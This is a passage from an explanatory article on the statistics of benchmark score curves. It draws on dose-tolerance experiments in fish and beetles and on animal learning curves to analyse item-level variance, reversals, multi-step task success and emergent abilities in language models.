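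Exposing survivors to the same dose again can help show whether tolerances are fixed or death is a matter of chance. Suppose a dose kills 50 of 100 fish, and the survivors recover completely before the second exposure. If tolerances are fixed, none of the 50 will die, because each has already withstood this dose. If death is a matter of chance, about 25 will die. A mixture of the two gives a number in between. For example, about 17 will die if lasting differences between fish and chance contribute equal variances to a normal distribution of log tolerances.

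Berkson reported an early experiment of this kind in 1951, and it did not support fixed tolerance. Half a century later, Newman and McCloskey noted that technical books and textbooks still gave fixed tolerance as the only explanation of the curve. They tested this explanation in two ways.

Their first test used an anesthetic, so that the same fish could respond more than once. They put 40 zebrafish one at a time into a benzocaine solution, timed how long each took to lose consciousness, and repeated this five times with a week's rest between trials. The same fish tended to lose consciousness quickly each time. After allowing for body weight and differences between trials, lasting differences between fish accounted for about 72% of the remaining variance in the logarithm of the time, and variation from trial to trial accounted for the other 28%. This fits a mostly fixed tolerance with some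 chance variation.

The second test was closer to the thought experiment. Researchers kept 360 mosquitofish in a strong salt solution and 160 in a weaker one. The strong solution killed 56% of the first group, many after the exposure had ended, while the weaker one killed none. After at least four weeks of recovery, fish from both groups went into the strong solution.

The second exposure lasted up to 387 hours, compared with 144 for the first, so some of the earlier survivors would eventually have died even if tolerances were fixed. But they should still have outlived the fish that had never faced a lethal dose. Given the spread of survival times in the experiment, removing the weakest 56% should have raised the median survival time by nearly 40%. The survivors lasted only about 11% longer, and the data are compatible with anything from 6% shorter to 30% longer. There was also no detectable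 difference when the experiment was repeated with pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, although the first exposure had killed 42% of the fish in the strong solution.

Newman and McCloskey concluded that neither fixed tolerance nor chance is a sufficient explanation alone, and that the mixture varies from case to case. That is a reasonable reading of one result that mostly favors fixed tolerance and two that mostly favor chance. Because the mixture varies, the 72% for zebrafish and benzocaine can't be carried over to another animal or poison, let alone to benchmark items.

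### Recovery between exposures

The test works only if the survivors are as healthy as before. If the first dose leaves lasting damage, the second can kill animals that would otherwise have withstood it, and fixed tolerance will look like chance. In *Death Dilemma and Organism Recovery in Ecotoxicology*, Ashauer, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) point out that in the example with 100 fish, no deaths in the second exposure would mean that tolerance is fixed, but 25 deaths could mean either that death is random or that tolerance is fixed and recovery was incomplete.

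Researchers exposed a small freshwater crustacean to 14 chemicals, usually in one-day pulses separated by intervals of varying length, and counted the survivors over time. They then fitted two models to each chemical's results, one with fixed tolerances and one with random death. Both models described the data adequately, but for every chemical the fixed-tolerance model needed slower recovery than the random-death model, as expected if slow recovery and chance can each explain the same deaths.

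Repeated runs of an AI model on one item avoid this problem, as long as the model starts each attempt afresh.

The most recent dispute concerns ground beetles. Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), in *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, collected beetles from unsprayed meadows and regularly sprayed oilseed rape fields. They gave 160 beetles from each habitat a droplet of insecticide, and after about a month randomly assigned the survivors to a second dose or a droplet of the solvent alone. They repeated the procedure for a third dose. The table shows the share that died after each treatment. The solvent groups in the first row had never received insecticide.

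| Dose | Meadow, insecticide | Meadow, solvent | Sprayed field, insecticide | Sprayed field, solvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53.8% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 12.5% |
| Second | 18.9% | 13.5% | 32.8% | 15.8% |
| Third | 6.7% | 26.7% | 11.8% | 9.1% |

The second dose killed 7 of 37 meadow beetles, hardly more than the solvent did. If chance alone had decided which beetles died, the second dose should have killed about the same proportion as the first. Unless the first dose made the survivors hardier, the lower death rate is good evidence of lasting differences between the beetles. The third row adds little, since only 15 meadow beetles and 17 field beetles got a third dose.

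The beetles from sprayed fields died at about the same rate after the first and second doses, as they would if death were random. Sowa and colleagues suggest that farmers' spraying had already killed the most sensitive beetles, leaving a population so uniform that its deaths only looked random. But uniformity alone can't explain the deaths after the second dose. If each beetle's tolerance is fixed, one that survives a dose and fully recovers will survive the same dose again, however narrow the range of tolerances. The deaths after the second dose must therefore involve either some chance or some damage left by the first.

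Sowa and colleagues had also fitted the two survival models, with mixed results for the meadow beetles. In *Correspondence on “Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles”*, Ashauer (2024) argued that a data-entry error had tripled the second and third exposures in those fits. After his correction, random death fitted better for both habitats, though not by enough to rule out fixed tolerance. He also objected that every beetle received the same droplet regardless of its size, so the smallest may have had about three times the dose per gram of the largest. When predicting which beetles die, however, small size is itself a kind of low tolerance, as long as the beetle stays small.

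Sowa and colleagues rejected the correction in their *Rebuttal to Correspondence* (2024). They objected that Ashauer's fit for the field beetles implied that about 9% of the recommended spraying concentration would kill half of them within a day, although only 28% had died at a concentration more than three times as high. They also argued that random death contradicts natural selection and would amount to "survival of the luckiest". This last argument is too strong, because although selection needs some differences in tolerance to be lasting and heritable, it can still work if luck decides many individual deaths.

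According to Ashauer, neither model fits consistently better across more than 100 data sets. Ecotoxicologists have therefore spent decades trying to decide between the two, which they can't do from the shape of the curve. Even with repeated exposure, they have managed it only in favorable cases.

### Smooth learning curves from abrupt learners

Psychologists who study learning ran into a similar problem with averages. They trained a group of animals on a task, plotted average performance against the number of trials, and usually got a smooth curve. The average would rise smoothly if each animal learned gradually, but it would also do so if each learned suddenly, some after ten trials and others after fifty.

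In *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956), the psychologist William Estes warned against reading the shape of individual learning from a group average. He recommended using averages to test a hypothesis about individuals, by working out the group curve it implies and comparing that curve with the data. A poor match counts against the hypothesis, but even when the match is good, a different hypothesis might fit equally well.

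Learning researchers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can watch the same animal throughout its training. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam did this in *The Learning Curve* (2004), using records from several standard experiments, including pigeons learning to peck a lit key, rabbits learning to blink at a signal and mice learning to find a platform in a pool. The group averages rose gradually, but most individual animals went from the untrained to the trained level abruptly, often in nearly a single step, and at very different points in training.

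The slope of such a group curve mostly reflects how widely the animals vary in when they begin to respond, so it is a poor measure of how fast any one animal learns. Gallistel and colleagues recommended recording how much training each animal had before it began to respond.

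## How success on a single item changes as models improve

The repeated-exposure test that toxicologists found so difficult is easy to run on language models, and researchers can run it on many models of different strength. A model sometimes gets different results on repeated attempts at the same item, and a stronger model sometimes fails an item that a weaker one solves. Items therefore do not always flip cleanly from failed to solved as models improve.

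### Variation between runs and between models

Suppose that models of a certain capability solve an item half the time on average. Each model may succeed on about half of its attempts. Or half of the models may always solve the item while the others never do, perhaps because it depends on a fact that was in only some models' training data. In both cases, the item response curve passes through 50% at that capability.

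Repeated runs of one model show only the variation between runs. If all the variation is between models, each model gives the same result every time, and the item seems to change abruptly from failure to success, although the capability at which this happens differs for each model. Gallistel and colleagues found the same thing in animals, where individuals learned abruptly but their average learning curve was smooth.

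The formula for the score curve describes models in general, so its item width w includes both variation between runs of the same model and variation between models with the same overall score. Measuring w therefore requires repeated runs as well as comparisons between such models.

### The between-item share of variance

Take a model whose score is S. If we pick an item at random and run the model on it once, the result is 1 with probability S and 0 otherwise, so its variance is S(1 − S). Writing pⱼ for the model's chance of solving item j, this variance splits into two parts:

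S(1 − S) = (variance of pⱼ across items) + (average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)).

The first part comes from differences between items, and the second from luck on a given item. The between-item share is the first part divided by the total. It is 1 if the model always solves some items and never solves the rest, and 0 if it has the same chance of solving each item. If it has a 90% chance on half the items and 10% on the rest, the share is 0.64.

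The share also equals the correlation, across items, between two runs of the same model. This makes it easy to calculate when the items' curves are normal ogives. In the varying-threshold description of a gradual item, two runs have the same difficulty b but independent shifts, so the correlation between their thresholds is

ρ = s² / (s² + w²),

the difficulty variance divided by the total variance. For a model at the average difficulty, the chance that both thresholds lie below its capability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), a standard result for correlated normal quantities. Subtracting S² = 1/4 and dividing by S(1 − S) = 1/4 gives

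between-item share at the midpoint = (2/π) · arcsin(ρ).

| Difficulty spread ÷ item width | Between-item share at the midpoint | How much shorter the climb would be if every item flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 11% |
| 2.4 | 0.65 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 3% |

The row for 2.4 is the earlier example, with a difficulty spread of 1.2 and an item width of 0.5. When the spread and the width are equal, the model's chances of success on the items are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses this distribution to show how much an evaluator gains by repeating runs. A third of the variance is between items, so repeating runs can remove at most the other two thirds.

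The share is lower away from the midpoint, even when the spread and width are the same. In the example, it falls from 0.65 at a score of 50% to 0.58 at a score of 10%, so shares are easiest to compare between models with similar scores.

Using only a few runs per item makes the share look too high. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on every item and attempts each one twice. It will solve about a quarter of the items both times and another quarter neither time, so the items will seem to differ when they don't. On average, K runs per item inflate the variance of the observed success rates by the within-item variance divided by K, and subtracting that amount removes the bias.

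### Repeated runs of language models

Evaluators seldom publish the item-level results needed for this calculation. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), they routinely discard them after computing the average. The paper's archive, OpenEval, contains 10.7 million responses to about 160,000 items.

The most useful published figures come from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran several models 64 times per question and reported the share under its older name, the intraclass correlation. The table gives their results for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools such as web search. Level 3 questions are the hardest. The shares include the correction for a finite number of runs, which changes each by less than 0.01.

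| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o score | GPT-4o share | GPT-5 score | GPT-5 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 23% | 0.56 | 62% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 86 | 23% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 26 | 7% | 0.30 | 44% | 0.63 |

The correction matters much more with fewer runs. With two runs, GPT-5's uncorrected share on level 1 is 0.80, and the correction lowers it to 0.77, the same as with 64 runs.

They also tested eight model set-ups on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Seven of the set-ups had shares between 0.61 and 0.73. The eighth, GPT-5 with web search, had the highest score, 77%, and the lowest share, 0.49.

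In most of these results, differences between items account for well over half of the variance. GPT-5's score on level 2 is close enough to 50% to use the midpoint formula. Its between-item share of 0.74 implies a difficulty spread about 3.4 times the item width, so the climb would be only 4% shorter if every item switched abruptly from failure to success. On level 3, the ratio is about 2.2 and the climb would be 9% shorter. These estimates count only variation between runs, and they assume normal ogives and normally distributed difficulties.

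Some of the within-item variance has little to do with the items, because Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run longer than two minutes as a wrong answer, and web searches can return different pages from one run to the next. Without these effects, the shares of variance between items would probably be higher.

They interpret GPT-4o's share of 0.30 on level 3 as inconsistent behavior. Its low score partly explains the share. If GPT-4o had the same ratio of spread to width as GPT-5 on these questions, its share at a score of 7% would be about 0.53. The rest of the gap may reflect real inconsistency, but a score of 7% on 26 questions is fewer than two right answers per run, which is very little to estimate a variance from.

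The width of an item's curve also depends on how evaluators use the model. Sampling many answers and selecting one by vote or score makes gradual items behave more like flips, even though the model is the same. If a model answers an item correctly in 60% of its attempts, the most common of many answers will nearly always be right. Choosing the best answer with an automatic scorer has a similar effect, except that the scorer may reliably choose a wrong answer. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) reports that when a scorer chose the answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the within-item variance was about a sixth of its theoretical maximum.

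### Models with the same score

Single-model shares don't measure variation between models. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) isolated this variation well in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They trained five sizes of BERT, an early language model, from BERT-Mini to BERT-Large. They pretrained ten copies of each size on general text from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each copy five times on a specific task, giving 50 models per size. Their main task was MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

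The 50 models of a given size were trained with the same recipe and had almost the same overall accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. But chance differences in training changed which items they got right. When two models differed only in the randomness of fine-tuning, one was right and the other wrong on 7% to 9% of the examples. For models from different pretraining runs, this rose to 10% or 11%. The published variances imply that the between-item share of the variance was about 0.72 for BERT-Mini and 0.63 for BERT-Large. The within-item share here comes from differences between trained models.

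A single model's answers to the same question can also change during training. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters through training, testing saved copies (checkpoints) at regular intervals. Results on some questions became stable, but many kept switching between right and wrong long after the early stages. Larger models weren't reliably more stable. Scores rose over the long run, but the typical question had no single point at which the model learned to answer it.

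The best evidence on different language models comes from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compares pairs of models item by item. It splits their differences into a persistent part, where one model is more likely to answer an item correctly, and a random part that would change on another run. At the usual settings for randomness in a model's answers, the random part was generally larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the persistent part typically had less than a quarter of the variance of the random part.

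Lowering the temperature, which controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word, changed this balance. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what short programs do, the chance part dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and the persistent part dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Making each model more consistent therefore turned variation between runs into variation between models, without making the models agree. This is a good reason not to treat a high single-model share as proof that an item flips at a fixed capability.

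Wang also grouped models with similar accuracy and pooled their answers to each item, which captures both kinds of variation. A beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the average accuracy, describes the items' success rates well. Its between-item share is exactly one half for any p. At the midpoint, this share would mean that the difficulty spread is about 1.6 times the item width and that the climb would be 16% shorter if every item flipped. The distribution is an approximation, and success rates clustered more strongly near 0 and 1 for more accurate models.

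The spread in item difficulty therefore still accounts for most of the width of the score curve in these data, but success on a single item rises more gradually as models improve than one would infer from repeated runs of a single model.

### New items solved and old items solved more reliably

Better models may score higher because they solve more items or because they solve the same items more often. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also used earlier results from ten models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. The models ran five times on each task under each set of conditions.

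A task counted as unlocked for a model if the model solved it in at least two runs, so a single lucky success was not enough. Newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks, and the newly unlocked tasks tended to be harder. The researchers then measured how often each model solved the tasks it had unlocked. Newer models solved them more reliably on five of the six benchmarks. This improvement would be impossible if tasks flipped from never solved to always solved, because every model would then solve its unlocked tasks on every run. The exception was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations whose partial-credit scores the researchers had to convert to right or wrong.

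The comparison probably understates the gain in reliability, because the tasks a newer model unlocks include harder ones that older models could not solve at all. However, success was unusually easy to achieve, since models could submit many answers within a run and needed only one to be correct. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems. The pattern still fits items whose success rates rise gradually with capability, as in the model of Truong and colleagues, where each question has its own curve in log compute.

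The BERT experiment suggests that the curves also differ in steepness. Zhong and colleagues grouped MNLI items by how often BERT-Medium got them right. Within a group, items that had improved more from Mini to Medium also tended to improve more from Medium to Large, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.33. If every item had the same curve, shifted left or right, items with equal success at Medium would not differ in their gains at either step, so there would be no correlation. The correlation is weak, though, and items that decline at both steps would also contribute to it.

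### Kaplun's image classifiers

The clearest early description of single-item curves comes from image recognition. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, took classifiers at different stages of training and plotted the chance of classifying one particular image correctly against the classifiers' overall accuracy. They sorted the resulting curves into four types:

- Easy images, which even poor classifiers get right.
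- Hard images, which even the best classifiers get wrong. Some of these are ambiguous or have the wrong label.
- "Compatible" images, on which the success rate closely follows overall accuracy, so that classifiers with 40% accuracy are right about 40% of the time.
- Non-monotone images, on which success falls over some range as overall accuracy rises.

Compatible images are evidence against pure flips, because an image with a fixed threshold would jump from 0% to 100% success when overall accuracy reached that threshold. A benchmark of only compatible images would have a between-item share of 0 at every score. But a compatible image's curve averages over separately trained classifiers, so it rules out only a threshold common to all of them. Each classifier could still learn the image suddenly.

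It is also hard to tell how often success on an image rose gradually. Kaplun and colleagues first set aside the non-monotone images, then matched each remaining curve to the closest of three templates: always right, always wrong, or equal to overall accuracy (labeled "compatible"). By that rule, even an image that flips abruptly from always wrong to always right counts as compatible if the flip happens between roughly 20% and 80% overall accuracy. The evidence for gradual improvement is therefore in the individual curves they display, and the proportion of images labeled compatible adds little.

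### Items that better models fail

Kaplun and colleagues used the non-monotone images to build CIFAR-10-Neg, a test set of 1,000 images on which accuracy falls as classifiers improve. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as birds and trucks. From a larger collection with the same categories, they chose the 100 images per category on which accuracy fell most. To exclude wrong labels, they kept only images that a much stronger pretrained model classified correctly.

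As a standard classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 points. The decline also appeared in a different type of network from the one used to choose the images, which suggests that it wasn't just noise made to look like a trend by selecting extreme cases. In networks first trained on other, larger image collections, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose with accuracy on CIFAR-10. This pretraining also removed nearly all the non-monotone curves from the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, so the reversals depended on how the networks were trained as much as on the images.

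Even with pretraining, larger language models do worse than smaller ones on some items, but these reversals are hard to separate from chance. When Zhong and colleagues compared one BERT-Large with one BERT-Base, the larger model was wrong on 4.5% of the MNLI examples that the smaller one got right. Most of that could have been chance. To estimate how much, they used all 50 models of each size and added a control comparison between two groups, each with equal numbers of large and small models. Any apparent decline between those groups had to be chance, so they subtracted its frequency from the frequency of decline observed between the small and large models.

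After this correction, BERT-Large was still worse than BERT-Base on at least 1.2% of MNLI examples, and worse than BERT-Mini on at least 4%. Across three tasks, the lower bound on the share of examples where Large was worse than Mini ranged from 1% to 4%, while overall accuracy improved by 2 to 10 points. Faulty labels explain only some of these cases. One of the researchers checked the labels of MNLI examples that Mini nearly always got right and Large nearly always got wrong, along with those of other examples, without knowing which group each example came from. The researcher found 66% of the labels correct in the first group and 86% in the second.

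Recent studies find reversals in much larger models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Large models did better than small ones on 48.1% of the problems and worse on 7.7%. All the models solved 17.3%, and none solved 9.8%. Each model answered each problem only once, and there was no control like the one in the BERT study, so an unknown part of the 7.7% is due to chance.

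Many of these reversals depended on the prompt. In a follow-up test, Hakim required short answers on the 115 problems that favored small models. The large models gained 26 percentage points and the small ones lost 3, which cut the small models' lead from 44 points to 15. The large models moved ahead on the problems that came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

Asking models to write out their reasoning can help too. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller vision-language model beat a larger one from the same family on part of a benchmark. When both models had to write out their reasoning, the larger one recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost. The smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, and the larger model overtook it in 101.

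Both studies retested comparisons chosen because larger models had done badly on them, so some of those results would have improved on any retest. In Hakim's experiment, though, the large models gained far more than the small ones lost, which suggests that the shorter answers themselves helped. An item's curve can therefore fall under one prompt and rise under another.

Reversals can also affect many related items at once. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of models trained to choose among given options. Partway through training the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 3,151 product-catalog questions fell from 75% to 30%. Over the same interval, accuracy on the general-knowledge part of the benchmark fell by less than a point, and it later recovered. The average alone would not have revealed the drop on the product-catalog questions.

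When some items flip from right to wrong as models improve, the score curve no longer equals the cumulative distribution of difficulty. Its slope is the density of items that models are starting to solve minus the density of items they are starting to fail. The net gain can be much smaller than the share of items that change. Using a less strict version of their estimate, Zhong and colleagues found that at least 21% of MNLI examples improved from Mini to Large and at least 6% got worse, while the overall score rose 10 points. Items that models permanently lose also lower the maximum score. If models permanently lose 4% of the items, the score cannot rise above 96%.

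## Other ways an S-shaped score curve can arise

A benchmark's score can follow an S-shaped curve even if every item is equally difficult. The grading rule can also change the curve's shape, and so can developers starting and later stopping work on a benchmark. Some of these explanations are alternatives to a spread of item difficulty, while others explain how that spread arises.

### Identical items that improve together

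The S-curve may come entirely from equally difficult items, each with a success rate that rises gradually, as in the first invented benchmark described earlier. This explanation needs no assumption about how designers choose questions. It is most plausible for items made from a template, such as four-digit additions, which are all about equally hard.

On a benchmark with identical items, the between-item share of the variance would be zero. The shares for GAIA and FRAMES are much higher, so their items cannot be identical.

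Another test is to give the model many attempts at each item and count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds. If every item has a 25.5% chance of being solved on each attempt, the model will solve about 95% of them within ten attempts. If instead half the items have a 50% chance and half have a 1% chance, the average on the first attempt is the same, but within ten attempts the model will solve nearly all of the easy half and only about a tenth of the hard half, or about 55% of all items.

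Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the second pattern when small language models attempted 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance across problems fell much more slowly, because the models were extremely unlikely to solve some problems on any given attempt.

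### Tasks that need many steps

If each step of an n-step task succeeds independently with probability p, and the model can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing the task is pⁿ.

| Success per step, p | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.97 | 97% | 74% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 61% |

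As p, the chance of success on each step, rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the success rate rises by 19 percentage points on a one-step task and by 80 on a ten-step task. On a 50-step task, nearly all of the gain comes after p reaches 0.95. Going from 10% to 90% success requires p to rise from 0.79 to 0.99 on a ten-step task, but only from 0.955 to 0.998 on a 50-step task.

Plotted against p, these curves only get steeper and have no upper bend. Plotted against capability, they do bend at the top, because p approaches 1 ever more slowly as capability rises. If p = σ(θ), the success rate climbs from 10% to 90% over 4.4 units of capability for one step, 3.2 for ten and 3.1 for fifty. The capability at which a model succeeds half the time is 0 for one step, 2.6 for ten and 4.3 for fifty. Going from ten steps to fifty therefore moves the rise to higher capability but hardly makes it steeper.

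For long tasks, 1 − p is close to e^(−θ) over the range that matters, so

pⁿ ≈ exp(−n·e^(−θ)) = exp(−e^(−(θ − ln n))).

The chance of success depends only on the gap between θ and ln n, so the logarithm of the number of steps, n, acts as the item's difficulty, apart from a constant. Tasks that vary in length therefore vary in difficulty too. If a benchmark's task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000 steps, the difficulties have a standard deviation of about 1.3, roughly the width of a single task's curve.

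The two accounts are alternatives only if all the tasks have about the same number of steps. To tell them apart, evaluators could count the steps in each task and run it repeatedly. If success depended only on the number of steps, tasks of the same length would have the same success rate.

### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through many actions. The evaluator METR had measured how long its test tasks take people, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

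P = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent should reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 19 minutes for 80% success. METR's estimate was 15.

This would produce an S-curve even on a benchmark with only one-hour tasks. An agent with a half-life of 15 minutes would score 6%, one with a half-life of an hour 50%, and one with a half-life of four hours 84%. The half-life has to grow about 22-fold to raise the score from 10% to 90%, which would take about 31 months at the seven-month doubling time METR found.

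In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the idea that the failure rate is constant. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve with a parameter k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k for AI agents were around 0.6.

But a constant failure rate can look like a falling one when tasks differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in 2025. Tasks with high failure rates lower the average success rate at short lengths, while at long lengths most of the remaining successes come from tasks with low failure rates. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curve of success against task length can't distinguish the two cases. In simulated data where each task had a constant failure rate but the rates differed between tasks, the fitted k was 0.53.

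Repeated runs can help test whether failure rates are constant within tasks. If they are, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed in all four runs of a one-hour task as in a single run of a four-hour task. This holds however much the tasks differ, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs should therefore be a quarter of its usual half-life. According to figures by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4.

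Zhao's own estimates showed no sign that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, they suggested that the rate rises. In the newer release, this result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising rate could mean that mistakes compound or that longer tasks are harder per minute.

Task length probably isn't the only thing that makes some tasks harder than others. When METR ran an agent several times on one task, all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. The half-life account explains only part of the spread of difficulty.

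### Smooth loss and all-or-nothing grading

Grading can sharpen a curve just as extra steps can. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's prediction loss is high when it gives little probability to the tokens that come next. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, yet researchers reported many "emergent" abilities that small models lacked and that appeared suddenly as models grew. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that these jumps came mainly from the choice of metric.

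Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right independently with probability p. Under exact-match grading, every digit must be right, so the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2 to 0.1, while the exact-match score climbs from 11% to 90%. Multiple-choice grading has an even sharper threshold, since the model gets no credit until it assigns the right option the highest probability.

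More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of these two grading rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested GPT-3 models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. The models improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong tokens, and with enough test questions even the smallest scored above chance on exact match. The jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models also disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the squared errors in a model's probabilities.

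However, a threshold on a single item produces a step, not an S. If the right option becomes the most probable one at a different capability level for each item, the metric explains why each item switches abruptly from wrong to right, and the spread of difficulty explains why the overall score climbs gradually. The two explanations compete only if all the items cross the threshold at the same capability level.

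Evaluators could check this by recording the probability of every option on every item, not only whether the answer was right. The wrong options matter because they set the threshold that the right option's probability must exceed. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast partly because the probabilities of the wrong options also fluctuate as models grow.

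### Jumps under continuous metrics

Jason Wei, whose 2022 paper defined emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. In his example, the answer to 15 + 23 should be 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He also gave examples where the jump remains, such as transliteration into phonetic symbols, where the loss itself has a sharp kink. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, add that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The answer 2724 differs from the correct 9724 in only one digit but is off by 7,000.

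Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training on 12 datasets. On eight of these, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two sets of mathematics word problems), models did no better than guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. On MMLU and the Chinese exam, the probability the models assigned to the right answer also stayed flat until then. Because four such different datasets had the same threshold, a shared obstacle seems a more likely explanation than a spread of item difficulty.

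Learning to answer in the required format may be one such obstacle. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with 500 million parameters, replaced its final layers with random values and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU examples. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the training text, the retrained models split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned to give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The split was also visible in the loss. This kind of jump is an alternative to the difficulty account, because a model that learns the format gains on the whole exam at once, so easy and hard items would start to improve together in item-level data.

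Performance on a single item can also jump. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right next token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved checkpoints. The jump came at a different time in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Copying the new patterns into the checkpoint before the jump gave that checkpoint most of the new ability.

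A smooth loss curve may be an average of many jumps, because averaging can hide sudden changes in the loss just as it hides flips in a benchmark score. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), training loss fell smoothly while different grammatical abilities improved at different checkpoints. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports sudden changes that became visible only after the researchers split the loss into components. The metric argument starts from smooth loss, but smooth loss doesn't show that each item improves smoothly.

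By 2026, the dispute had narrowed. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and that researchers still don't know which jumps reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Sun and Wang, as summarized by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks in data from thousands of models. Each model could still have learned abruptly if different models learned at different points, as the animals did in the learning experiments.

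### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A score can also stay flat because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this in 56 language models, plotting results against log compute. They used MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks on arithmetic, Persian question answering, Hindu knowledge, conceptual combinations and analogies. All six are multiple-choice tests on which accuracy stays flat and then rises sharply.

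They first chose the take-off point by eye, at about 3 × 10²² training operations for MMLU. They then scored each model on each question as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to the right option, relative to the other options listed. A question's difficulty was its average score among models below the take-off point. They sorted the questions by difficulty and divided them into equal groups, ten for the most detailed plots and three for the comparison of all six datasets.

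As compute increased, results on the hardest questions got worse before they improved, while results on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly canceled out until results on the easiest questions began to improve for the second time, which was also about when overall accuracy began to rise sharply. The strength of the pattern varied between the six datasets.

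Wu and Lo suggest that larger models at first choose distractors in the hard questions. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave 29% to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't" and 18% to the correct one.

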